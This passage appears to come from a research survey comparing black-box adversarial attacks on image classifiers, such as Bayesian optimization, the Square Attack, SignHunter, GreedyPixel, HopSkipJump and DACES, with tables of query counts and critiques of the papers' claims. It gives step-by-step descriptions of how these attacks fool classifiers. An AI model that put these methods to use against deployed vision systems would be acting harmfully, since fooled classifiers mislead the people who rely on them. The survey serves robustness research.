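With 1,000 queries, choosing Perlin patterns at random easily beat the bandit attack. L-BFGS, a standard method that follows estimated gradients, did worse than random choice because it got stuck in poor regions. Bayesian optimization succeeded on about as many images as random choice, and Co and colleagues suggest that the limited range of patterns caps the success rate. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, switching from the bandit attack to random Perlin patterns cut the mean number of queries from 429 to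 117, a factor of 3.7. Adding Bayesian optimization cut it to 80, a further factor of 1.5.

Co and colleagues report a fivefold gain over random choice, based on average queries per successful attack, but they calculated the two averages differently. For random choice, they divided the 1,000 patterns by the number that fooled the classifier on each image. If only one pattern worked on an image, that image counts as 1,000 queries, although an attacker who found the pattern within the budget would have needed about 500 on average. This makes random choice look worse than if its queries had been counted the same way as the Bayesian attack's. Their claim of a 100-fold improvement over existing attacks also compares results from different budgets. The bandit attack's 888 queries come from a limit of 10,000, and with that limit it succeeded on more images.

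The goal of a second test was to find one pattern that fools the classifier on as many images as possible. Within 100 evaluations, Bayesian optimization found patterns that worked on 70% to 73% of images, at least as good as the top 2% of random patterns. But 100 random patterns have an 87% chance of including one from that top 2%, so Bayesian optimization's advantage over random search was probably modest here too.

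### High-dimensional Bayesian optimization since 2024

Recent work suggests that Gaussian processes failed in large spaces partly because of how researchers set them up. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) changed only one assumption, making the expected length scale grow with the number of variables. According to *BO-Arena* (2026), it grows with the square root of that number. Typical distances grow at the same rate, so in the earlier example the correlation between two random points would stay at 0.44 instead of vanishing. The model now assumes a smoother loss, so it can learn from distant queries. With this change, the standard method clearly beat specialized ones on several real-world problems.

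Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trace many of the earlier failures to poor starting values for the length scales. These values make the gradients used to fit the model vanish, so the fitting makes no progress. They also found that searching near good past points works better in large spaces. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) questions whether each variable should have its own length scale when data are scarce, as they were in the attacks of Shukla and colleagues.

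Another approach uses a better initial prediction. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) set the model's mean to the loss of a surrogate network. They report fewer queries than earlier attacks, but part of the saving comes from information already in the surrogate.

Suwandi and Yin tested standard Bayesian optimization, the version with scaled length scales, and random search on untargeted attacks. They did not shrink the search space, which had 784 variables for handwritten digits and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean number of queries over ten runs.

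| Optimizer | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1,971 | 3,222 |
| Standard Bayesian | 1,589 | 2,563 |
| Bayesian with scaled length scales | 1,381 | 2,114 |
| TuRBO | 1,143 | 1,239 |
| GRAPE | 216 | 341 |

Scaling the length scales saved only 13% to 18% compared with the standard method. Suwandi and Yin describe fitting all the models with the same procedure, which chooses length scales by maximum likelihood, so the scaled assumption may have had less influence than its inventors intended. TuRBO, which restricts the search to a region around the best point, did better. Suwandi and Yin's own method, GRAPE, estimates the gradient at the current point with the Gaussian process, makes a few queries to refine the estimate, and then moves in the direction with the largest expected decrease. GRAPE needed about a ninth as many queries as random search in the same space.

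These counts are hard to reconcile with those of Ru and colleagues, whose standard version averaged 225 queries over successful targeted attacks on full-size digits with the same bound of 0.3. Suwandi and Yin's standard version took seven times as many queries for an easier goal. Differences in the images, the networks and the model's settings may account for some of this gap.

The new methods therefore weaken the claim that Bayesian attacks need a small search space, at least for images with about a thousand variables. A 224 × 224 colour image has 147 times as many variables as Suwandi and Yin's CIFAR-10 search, and no one seems to have tested the methods at that size yet.

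## Random search with designed or learned proposals

Attacks that search over tiles or low-frequency waves make neighbouring pixels change together by reducing the number of variables. The Square Attack does this through its random trial changes, without reducing the number of variables. Its optimizer is about as simple as possible, so it helps to show how many queries the choice of trial changes can save on its own.

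### How the Square Attack works

Because strong l-infinity perturbations tend to lie at the limit, the l-infinity version of the Square Attack changes each value only by +ε or −ε, apart from clipping:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe has a random sign, +ε or −ε, in each colour channel.
2. The attacker chooses a square of a scheduled size in a random position and draws one random sign for each channel.
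3. Inside the square, the attacker replaces the current change with +ε or −ε according to those signs, clips the result to valid pixel values and submits the image.
4. If the loss has fallen, the attacker keeps the new square. If not, the attacker goes back to the previous image.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller squares until the classifier makes a mistake or the budget runs out.

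On a 224-pixel image, the first squares are 50 pixels wide and cover 5% of it. Their width falls to 35 pixels after 10 steps, 25 after 50, 18 after 200 and eventually 3. This schedule depends only on the number of steps, so past query results affect the search only through the image the attacker has kept.

If the squares shrink to a single pixel, as they do on CIFAR-10 with the usual settings, the search can reach any combination of +ε and −ε. On ImageNet the squares stop shrinking at 3 pixels wide, and the last one accepted always leaves a uniform 3 × 3 block, so the search can't produce a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard. This still restricts the search much less than a grid of tiles does, so the attack's structure is almost entirely in its proposals.

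### What each part of the design saves

Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the accept-or-reject rule and varied the rest of the attack. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, a normally trained ResNet-50, an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The scattered versions changed as many pixels per trial as a square would, but chose them at random across the image. Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so failures don't distort the average query counts.

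| Pixels changed in each trial | Random signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Every value separately | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | Every value separately | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Every value separately | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
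| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The full design needed 73 queries, 5.5 times fewer than the 401 needed by scattered pixels with separate signs. None of that saving comes from having fewer variables, and the rule for accepting a change stayed the same, so none comes from better use of past answers either.

The effects of shape and sign depend on each other. Grouping the changed pixels into a square instead of scattering them cut the mean number of queries by a factor of 2.6 when every value had its own sign, and by 4.6 when each channel had one sign. Using one sign per channel cut the mean by a factor of only 1.2 for scattered pixels, but 2.1 for squares.

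More uniform changes are not always better. Giving all three channels the same sign raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 129, probably because it left only two possible colours for each square instead of eight. Keeping the pixels together mattered more than the exact shape. Rectangles averaged 93 queries, perhaps partly because their sides were random multiples of the planned width, which made their areas vary widely.

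The striped start mainly helped on easy images. With squares, it cut the median query count from 26 to 11 and the mean from 91 to 73. With scattered pixels, it cut the median from 132 to 48 but left the mean almost unchanged.

Over ten runs with different random seeds, the full attack's mean query count had a standard deviation of 2. The mean stayed below 140 for every initial square size tested, from 1.25% to 40% of the image. But the ablation used the 5% size, which worked best for the full attack, so scattered pixels might have done better with another setting.

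The random search in the first row of the table uses no tiles, squares or stripes, yet it averaged 393 queries and never failed, which is evidence against the argument that small search spaces explain efficiency. In the same paper, the tiled bandit attack averaged 727 queries on ResNet-50 and failed on 1.4% of images. Random search probably does better partly because it uses the whole perturbation bound from its first query, while the bandit attack builds up its perturbation in steps. It may also help that random search tries only +ε and −ε, which leaves far fewer possible perturbations.

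Under the l2 bound, a larger change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image, so each trial removes the change from one square window and uses the freed norm to strengthen the change in another. The choice of signs matters here too. On ResNet-50, this version averaged 616 queries and failed on 0.7% of images. With a separate random sign for every value, it averaged 1,050 queries and failed on 3.3%.

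### Why squares might work

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to the filters in convolutional networks. Each filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum over a small window of pixels. For a given bound, the most an attacker can change that sum depends on how many pixels in the window they change. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square fully covers the largest number of windows.

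Suppose the attacker changes 36 pixels and the filters are 3 × 3. A 6 × 6 square contains 4 × 4 = 16 complete filter windows. A 4 × 9 rectangle contains 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle contains none. Scattered pixels would rarely fill even one window. The small difference between the square and the 4 × 9 rectangle is consistent with how well rectangles did in the ablation.

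The argument concerns only the largest possible change in a filter's output, which requires the signs of the pixel changes to match the signs of the filter's weights. The weights of an edge-detecting filter often add up to zero, so a uniform square changes the filter's output only along the square's border. The argument also doesn't explain why one-pixel stripes are such a good starting point, since the stripes vary inside every window.

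The gradient gives a second reason why a single sign helps. If all the pixels in a 10 × 10 square have a gradient of 1 and each moves by 2ε, one shared sign changes the loss by about 200ε. With independent signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is about 16ε. Tiles also depend on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. Real gradients are much less uniform, so the measured saving was only about twofold.

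Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search brings the gradient close to zero on a smooth loss without a perturbation bound, provided the proposals can make progress in every direction. Squares with independent signs meet this condition, but uniform squares don't. For example, if the gradient alternates in sign like a checkerboard, a uniform square with an even width makes no progress, to a first approximation. The proof therefore covers the version with independent signs, which averaged 153 queries, but not the version with uniform squares, which averaged 73.

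They also tested three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip some pixels. The attack never failed and averaged between 48 and 86 queries, so its success doesn't seem to depend on the standard filter layout. These were still convolutional networks, so the filter argument may not apply to vision transformers.

### Blocks that shrink during the search

The Parsimonious attack and SignHunter, the two coarse-to-fine attacks, also try only +ε and −ε, but they work through their blocks systematically instead of at random.

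*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* describes an attack that starts on ImageNet with an 8 × 8 grid in each channel, or 192 blocks, all set to −ε. The attacker measures how much switching each block to +ε would help and ranks the blocks by that gain. Before switching the top block, the attacker measures its gain again, because earlier switches may have changed it. If the block no longer leads, it goes back into the ranking with its new value. After this pass, the attacker checks whether switching any blocks back would help, then splits every block into four and repeats. The attacker handles the blocks in batches of 64 to avoid using too many queries before making any change.

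If a block's gain can only shrink as more blocks switch, the attack can skip remeasuring blocks whose old gain was low, which saves queries. This property, called submodularity, doesn't strictly hold for classifiers. The paper gives a counterexample but finds that the method still works well.

The search starts with 192 variables and grows to 768, then 3,072, and nearly 200,000 if the blocks shrink to single pixels. Most attacks succeed while the blocks are still large. The median on Inception v3 is 237 queries, slightly more than the 192 needed to measure each starting block once. The attack also kept a high success rate when it started with only 12 blocks, so an attacker who can refine the grid doesn't need to guess the right block size in advance.

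*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, which estimates only the sign of each value in the gradient. The attacker guesses all the signs and flips them all at once, then flips the first half, the second half, each quarter, each eighth and so on, undoing any flip that makes the result worse. If the loss is close to linear, then with about two queries per pixel value, SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as a one-step attack that follows the sign of the true gradient.

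Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly say that SignHunter uses no prior knowledge about images, and that its search space on ImageNet is about 36 times larger than that of the bandit attack. In practice it works at a much coarser resolution. After 471 queries, its mean on Inception v3, it is flipping runs of about 1,050 values and has divided the image into no more than 512 pieces. Software usually stores images row by row, so each run is a horizontal band one to four rows high, depending on how the colour channels are arranged. This storage order makes neighbouring pixels change together. Shuffling the pixels before the attack would show how much this helps.

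The table compares these attacks with CMA-ES on a fixed 50 × 50 grid of tiles. All results are for Inception v3 with an l-infinity bound of 0.05, and the means cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Untargeted failure rate | Untargeted mean | Untargeted median | Targeted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 4,584 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 | 8,814 |
| CMA-ES on tiles | 0.8% | 630 | 259 | 6,662 |
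| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 | 7,184 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square Attack and SignHunter themselves but copied the figures for the other attacks, so the test images differ. SignHunter was the only one of the four attacks to fail on any targeted images (1.1%), and they ran its targeted test on only 100 images.

In untargeted attacks, the Square Attack needed less than a third as many queries as the Parsimonious attack, although it keeps much less information from past queries. Its early changes are also much larger. The first square covers three times the area of the first Parsimonious block and can change all three channels at once. In targeted attacks, the Square Attack's lead over the Parsimonious attack shrank from a factor of 3.7 to 1.6, and its lead over CMA-ES from 3.2 to 1.5. Learning from past queries seems to help more in longer searches, but the Square Attack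 also used a different loss for targeted attacks because the margin loss worked poorly there.

The Parsimonious paper also reports targeted tests on Inception v3 in which a tiled attack did worse than one that searched every pixel. NES, which searched every pixel, averaged 16,284 queries and succeeded on 99.7% of images, while the tiled bandit attack averaged 26,421 and succeeded on 92.3%. If each failure counts as 100,000 queries, the bandit attack needed about twice as many as NES. The paper retuned the bandit attack's step sizes for targeted attacks but apparently not its tile size, so a different tile size might have narrowed the gap.

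### Learning the proposals

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) replaces the Square Attack's manually tuned schedule with two small neural networks. One sets the size of each square from the number of queries so far and the share of recent squares that helped. The other selects one of the eight possible colours based on each colour's recent success. The position of the square stays random.

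The two networks in the Meta Square Attack were trained on CIFAR-10 images with full access to a single classifier, and each proposal was rewarded for the immediate change in the loss. The attack needs no gradients from its target. It carries over rules for choosing sizes and colours from the training classifier, but no information about particular images.

The size network in the Meta Square Attack makes smaller changes when few trials succeed, like the step-size rule in the (1+1)-ES. Unlike the original Square Attack, it therefore uses past query results to choose its next proposal, but both attacks search the same pixels.

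Yatsura and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attack. On 16 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the learned version lowered robust accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points more than the better of two hand-designed schedules within 500 queries. The advantage shrank to 3.9 points at 1,000 queries, 1.6 at 2,500 and 0.4 at 5,000. Learning mostly made the attack faster, since a hand-designed schedule nearly caught up by 5,000 queries.

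Most of the early gain came from the learned square sizes. On one of these networks, the learned sizes alone lowered robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.6% to 76.9%, and adding the learned colours made no difference. At 2,500 queries, the colours lowered it by another 0.8 points. The colour network learned to favour black and white squares, which change all three channels in the same direction.

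The gains were much larger in targeted attacks on normally trained ImageNet networks, even though the attack was trained only on CIFAR-10. The success rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and cover only images that each network had classified correctly.

| Network | Query budget | Hand-designed schedule | Learned proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,500 | 19.1% | 64.0% |
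| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 55.5% | 84.3% |
| VGG-16-BN | 2,500 | 31.3% | 78.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 5,000 | 76.8% | 95.3% |
| Inception v3 | 2,500 | 8.6% | 22.6% |
| Inception v3 | 5,000 | 22.9% | 36.2% |

Some of this improvement may come from a weak baseline. The hand-designed schedule started with squares covering 1% of the image, a setting that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used with a budget of 100,000 queries. Larger squares might have worked better in this comparison, which allowed far fewer queries.

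On an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, the usual schedule of square sizes for untargeted attacks left a robust accuracy of 50.6% after 500 queries. A second hand-designed schedule, which starts with squares covering 80% of the image, left 45.2%, and the learned proposals left 43.3%. Starting with larger squares therefore gave about three-quarters of the learned proposals' improvement. The published ablations don't test the size network's two inputs separately, so the rest could come from a better fixed schedule, from adapting to each image, or from both.

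### One pixel at a time

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, changes one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. It uses a surrogate network to order the pixels, starting with those that have the largest gradients.

GreedyPixel uses eight queries per pixel, so one pass over a 224 × 224 image takes 401,408 queries. A budget of 20,000 covers 2,500 pixels, or about 5% of the image. With that budget and a perturbation bound of 4/255, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images against ResNet-50 and averaged 13,152 queries. The averages reported for different budgets are consistent with each other only if they count each failure at the full budget, so successful attacks took about 8,600 queries on average.

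Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the Square Attack, with the same bound and also on ResNet-50, averaged 652 queries and failed on 0.3% of images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises its average to about 680, roughly a nineteenth of GreedyPixel's. The two tests used different images and perhaps different network weights, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

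The surrogate made little difference to GreedyPixel's query count. With the pixels visited in random order, the attack averaged 14,149 queries and had a success rate of 54.9%, so the surrogate's order saved 7% of the queries. Using the target network's own gradients to set the order lowered the average to 7,826 and raised the success rate to 86.1%. Even with those gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have, GreedyPixel needed over ten times as many queries as the Square Attack.

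GreedyPixel needs many more queries on larger images. On CIFAR-10, where one pass takes 8,192 queries, it succeeded on every image with an average of 1,997. On ImageNet pictures cropped to 64 × 64 pixels, it averaged 3,259 queries with a budget of 100,000. At 224 × 224 pixels, it needed an average of about 23,000 queries to reach a similar success rate.

But the number of variables can't be the whole explanation, because random search over scattered pixels has just as many. It averaged 393 queries on ResNet-50 with the larger bound of 0.05. The Square Attack needed about nine times as many queries when the bound was reduced from 0.05 to 4/255. If the scattered-pixel search slowed down by the same factor, it would need about 3,500 queries, still far fewer than GreedyPixel. The first trial of the scattered-pixel search changes about 2,500 pixels with a single query, as many as GreedyPixel can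 visit with its whole budget.

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks that change blocks of pixels search only part of the space open to pixel-by-pixel changes, so they can't guarantee the best perturbation even with unlimited queries. This is true of fixed tiles, but not of a Square Attack whose squares shrink to one pixel. The guarantee also matters little when the query budget runs out after a pixel-by-pixel search has covered only 5% of the image. Another advantage of GreedyPixel is that its changes are very hard to see. In a small user study, participants judged 49 of 50 GreedyPixel examples from ImageNet, made under the 4/255 bound, to be indistinguishable from the originals.

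### What remains of the claim about search spaces

These results weaken the claim that smaller search spaces account for most of the saved queries. The Square Attack can reach nearly every combination of pixel changes, yet it beat tiled attacks with far fewer variables, including the Bayesian attack at budgets of up to 200 queries. CBO also improved when it switched from searching a small space of squares to searching all pixels with square-shaped changes.

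The evidence supports a broader version of the claim, that making neighbouring pixels change together saves queries. Fixed tiles, shrinking blocks and random squares all do this. For untargeted attacks on convolutional networks, the choice of such changes can matter more than a sophisticated optimizer, since a plain accept-or-reject rule beat CMA-ES on tiles by a factor of about three. On targeted attacks, the smaller lead over CMA-ES and the gains of the Meta Square Attack suggest that the optimizer may matter more.

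It is less clear whether moving the structure from the search space into the proposals saves queries by itself. The Square Attack is not restricted to a grid, but it also differs from tiled attacks in its start, its use of the full bound and its very large early squares. The ablation does not test squares confined to a fixed grid. Running the same accept-or-reject rule on a grid, with the same start and the tile size tuned for the budget, would measure the effect of free placement.

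## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Hiding the scores makes an attack much harder but doesn't change the main findings about search spaces. On ImageNet, a smaller search space saves a label-only attack about as many queries as it saves NES. The choice of optimizer also matters, mostly early in the attack, and the best optimizer depends on the network.

### Walking along the decision boundary

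A label tells the attacker something only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Most label-only attacks therefore work like the boundary attack, moving a misclassified image towards the original while keeping the label wrong. HopSkipJump, the usual baseline, repeats three steps:

1. From a misclassified image x on the boundary, the attacker tries B small random changes, δu₁ to δu_B. Let φ be +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimated gradient is g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.
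2. The attacker moves the image along g, deeper into the misclassified region.
3. The attacker moves it back towards the original by binary search, halving the interval that contains the boundary with each query.

At the boundary, labels are almost as useful as scores for estimating the gradient. Li and colleagues proved that for small changes in B perpendicular directions, the expected cosine between the gradient estimate g and the true gradient is c√(rB/k), where k is the number of variables and r is the share of the gradient's squared length inside the search space. In large spaces c is about 0.8, while exact scores would give a cosine of about √(rB/k). A label-only attacker therefore needs only about 1.6 times as many directions for an equally good estimate. More of the extra queries come from starting far from the original image and having to return to the boundary after every step.

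Every image the attacker keeps is misclassified, so a plain success rate would be 100% from the start. Researchers instead report the l2 distance to the original after a given number of queries, or the share of images within some distance. *SurFree* (Maho, 2021) gives an example in which the distance for rival attacks stays flat while they use queries to estimate a gradient, then drops when they take a step.

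Late in an attack, tripling the number of queries may shorten the distance by only a third, so a percentage reduction in distance doesn't translate into the same percentage reduction in queries.

### HopSkipJump in three smaller spaces

Li and colleagues kept HopSkipJump's three steps and changed only the source of the random directions. They ran targeted attacks on ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. Each smaller space had 9,408 variables, a sixteenth of the full number. The table shows the share of images on which the attack came within an l2 distance of 12.3 or 3.9. We converted these distances from mean squared errors.

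| Search space | Within 12.3, 5,000 queries | Within 12.3, 10,000 queries | Within 12.3, 20,000 queries | Within 3.9, 10,000 queries | Within 3.9, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 16% | 50% | 84% | 6% | 28% |
| Bilinear grid | 40% | 74% | 98% | 32% | 70% |
| Low-frequency waves | 42% | 76% | 96% | 30% | 66% |
| Learned patterns | 36% | 74% | 98% | 20% | 68% |

At the shorter distance, the bilinear version did slightly better with 10,000 queries than the full-size version did with 20,000. It therefore needed about half as many queries, close to the reduction Guo and colleagues measured for NES.

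This agrees fairly well with the formula. Li and colleagues say a space of this size can hold half of the gradient, which raises the cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.06. The formula gives 0.06 if "half" refers to squared length and 0.04 if it refers to length, so the cosine grows by a factor of 2 to 3. HopSkipJump sets its step length in advance, so its progress should grow roughly in proportion to the cosine.

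The choice among the three smaller spaces made little difference. The test used 50 images, so a gap of two percentage points is one image. Patterns learned from the gradients of five other networks did no better than waves or a bilinear grid. Li and colleagues suspect that they used too few gradients to find the best patterns.

They also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, using one pair of pictures for each. On one service, the full-size attack still left a face with two pairs of eyes after more than 6,000 queries, while the attacks in smaller spaces produced smoother and smaller changes.

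### Directions closer to natural images

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain these savings differently in *Less is More*. Natural photographs occupy a tiny part, called the data manifold, of the space of possible images. Pixel noise takes an image off the manifold, while changes to shapes or shading can keep it close. Garcia and colleagues argue that with fewer variables, each variable's gradient contains more information about the manifold, so the attacker finds directions that are more natural. They calculated this for a simple model of two classes with bell-shaped distributions. For real attacks, their argument gives only an upper limit on how much the attacker can learn. This doesn't guarantee that the attacker learns more with fewer variables, so their explanation of real attacks depends on their experiments.

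The tests used untargeted HopSkipJump attacks on 200 images with up to 25,000 queries. An attack succeeded if it came within an l-infinity distance of 0.031, so these results don't measure l2 distance. The efficiency score in the table is the area under the curve of success rate against queries, apparently scaled so that the best attack tested scores 1. FID compares the original and adversarial images as groups, using features from a neural network, and LPIPS estimates how different each pair looks to a person. Lower values mean more natural or more similar images.

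| Search space | Efficiency, ordinary ResNet-50 | Efficiency, adversarially trained network | FID, ordinary ResNet-50 | LPIPS, ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value | 0.832 | 0.344 | 1.99 | 0.51 |
| 64 × 64 grid | 0.947 | 0.655 | 2.87 | 0.80 |
| 32 × 32 grid | 0.950 | 0.771 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 16 × 16 grid | 0.890 | 0.777 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

All three bilinear grids made the attack more efficient, but the measures of naturalness don't explain why. The 64 × 64 grid was among the most efficient on the ordinary network, yet it had the worst FID. LPIPS rose on every grid, which suggests that the altered pictures looked less like the originals. The rise was at least 0.25, and the average over nearly 200 images is uncertain by only about 0.02, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Garcia and colleagues treat it as negligible because it is within the standard deviation, but the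 standard deviation describes the spread between images, not the uncertainty in their average. A simpler explanation is that coarse grids hold an unusually large share of the gradient. This fits the efficiency scores without any claim about natural images.

It also fits the results for the adversarially trained network, where the 16 × 16 grid more than doubled the efficiency score. Adversarial training concentrates gradients at low frequencies, so a coarse grid should help more against such a network.

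On CIFAR-10, smaller search spaces hurt attacks on the ordinary network. The efficiency score fell from 0.967 when searching over every pixel to 0.950 on a 16 × 16 grid, 0.804 on 8 × 8 and 0.485 on 4 × 4. In a separate run with 40,000 queries, the full-size attack succeeded on every image and the 4 × 4 version on 47.2%. The 4 × 4 grid has only 48 variables, which allowed over 800 queries per variable, so for many images the grid probably contained no adversarial example within the bound. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the 16 × 16 grid helped, raising the score from 0.537 to 0.720.

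The benefit also depended on the optimizer. On the ordinary ImageNet network, Sign-OPT scored 0.142 when searching every pixel and between 0.108 and 0.143 on bilinear grids. RayS, which doesn't estimate a gradient, was the best attack in all these tests. It searches over blocks that get smaller as the attack proceeds, much as the Parsimonious attack and SignHunter do.

Garcia and colleagues also built a version of HopSkipJump that starts on a small grid and doubles the grid's width when a simple model of past answers stops fitting well. It scored 0.905 on the ordinary ImageNet network and 0.907 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. A well-chosen fixed space did better on both, but the adaptive version avoided the large loss from a grid that was too coarse.

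### Four ways to shrink the space for DACES

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) tests four reductions with one optimizer. Its attack, DACES, uses diagonal CMA-ES to minimize the l2 distance to the original image, plus a large penalty if the classifier still gives the right label.

The attacker samples around the original image and enlarges the step size by about half in each generation until at least one sample fools the classifier. From then on, CMA-ES adapts as usual. Computing distances requires no queries, so the attacker ranks the points by their distance from the original image and submits only the closest ones, about six out of 23, assuming that the rest are misclassified. If at least three-quarters of the submitted points are classified correctly, the attacker checks the whole generation. Submitting fewer points allowed 80% more generations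 within the same query budget.

The table gives the results on ResNet-50 after 30,000 queries. The variable counts in the first two rows come from the paper's example grids, and those for the sparse grid assume the paper's example of one pixel in every 3 × 3 block.

| Reduction | Approximate variables | Pixels the attack can change | Mean l2 distance | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling | 768 | all | 1.0 | 0% |
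| Bilinear upsampling | 588 | all | 1.2 | 0% |
| Sparse grid of pixels | 16,000 | 11% | 12.8 | 4% |
| Selected region | 81,000 | 54% | 28.8 | 12.5% |

Duwe and colleagues attribute the poor results of the last two methods to the limited number of pixels they can change, but the region covers far more pixels than the sparse grid and still did worse. The linear model better explains this ranking. The sparse grid is like a random subspace and holds about a ninth of the gradient's squared length, so G is about 1. Choosing a region also gives little improvement unless it happens to contain the most sensitive pixels, and it leaves far more variables to search.

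The loss of attacking power is also too small to explain the distances. In the linear model, the shortest adversarial change would be about three times as long on the sparse grid as in the full space, and about 1.4 times as long in the region. The attack probably ran out of queries long before it found changes that short.

The region method can also miss the object entirely if the object has little red in it, because the method selects the largest bright patch in the picture's smoothed red channel. An earlier score-based CMA-ES attack used the same method and succeeded on over 95% of ImageNet images, so the method limits an attack much more when the attacker sees only labels.

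Tiling and bilinear upsampling differed much less. On normally trained networks, bilinear upsampling was slightly better up to about 5,000 queries, and tiling was generally better after that. On adversarially trained networks, tiling was better throughout.

### Two evolution strategies on bilinear grids

Duwe and colleagues also ran the (1+1)-CMA-ES attack that Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. This attack uses bilinear upsampling too, so comparing it with the bilinear version of DACES comes close to testing the optimizer alone.

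The (1+1)-CMA-ES keeps one misclassified image and tries one random change per query. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to the direction of the original image, so it nearly always increases the distance to it. The attacker therefore also moves the image slightly towards the original, and keeps the result if it is closer and still misclassified. The attacker changes only 5% of the grid values at a time, more often choosing those that have helped before.

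The table gives median l2 distances on 200 ImageNet images per network, averaged over seven networks.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES, tiling | 20.08 | 2.38 | 1.58 |
| DACES, bilinear | 21.19 | 2.94 | 1.76 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES, bilinear | 41.98 | 3.84 | 1.76 |
| HopSkipJump | 21.95 | 4.35 | 2.67 |
| CGBA | 19.67 | 7.38 | 3.77 |
| Triangle Attack | 8.91 | 6.12 | 5.46 |

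The bilinear version of DACES halved the distance reached by the (1+1)-CMA-ES at 1,000 queries and led by 23% at 10,000, but the two were level at 30,000. Much of the early lead may come from the starting point. DACES starts at the original image and expands outwards, while the (1+1)-CMA-ES starts from random pixel values and has to move back towards the original. In an ablation, Duwe and colleagues removed DACES's initial search and, separately, its automatic tuning. Each change made the attack worse up to about 10,000 queries but had little effect after that. Submitting every point in each generation did the most harm, at nearly all budgets, so selective querying is a real gain from the optimizer.

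The two attacks may have searched grids of different sizes. Dong and colleagues used a 45 × 45 grid per channel, or 6,075 variables, in their face experiments. Duwe and colleagues don't give the grid size they used when they ran that attack on ImageNet. They took its code from a benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), who state in the appendix to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* only that they kept the default settings. If the ImageNet runs used the same grid as the face experiments, the attack had about ten times as many variables as the 588 in DACES's bilinear example, and some of DACES's early lead could come from its smaller search space.

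Tuning was also unequal. Duwe and colleagues used an automatic configuration program to choose DACES's settings, including the grid size, but kept the other attacks at their original settings. The program minimized the area under the curve of distance against queries, the same measure they used to rank the attacks. A tuned (1+1)-CMA-ES might have closed the gap sooner.

### When the best optimizer changes with the network

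Results differ widely across the seven networks, which an average doesn't show. The next table gives each network's median after 30,000 queries. "AT" marks adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 | ViT | ResNet-50, AT | ResNet-101, AT | VGG-16, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES, tiling | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 2.25 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| DACES, bilinear | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.92 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
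| (1+1)-CMA-ES, bilinear | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 2.30 | 2.49 | 2.13 | 1.47 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 2.63 | 3.42 | 6.38 | 1.95 |
| CGBA | 4.36 | 5.86 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 2.29 | 11.15 | 0.95 |

CGBA estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, draws a semicircle between the original and the current image in the plane containing that direction, and searches along it for a closer misclassified image. This worked very well on VGG-16 and the vision transformer, where CGBA's images were about half as far from the original as those of DACES with tiles, but badly on the ordinary ResNets. The method is sensitive to how the boundary curves, which probably differs between networks. Duwe and colleagues tested only CGBA-H, one of its two versions, because the other failed in most cases.

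The two bilinear evolution strategies tied overall, but the (1+1)-CMA-ES did much better on the ordinary VGG-16 and DACES did better on the adversarially trained ResNets. The choice of optimizer therefore still mattered at 30,000 queries, even on the same kind of grid.

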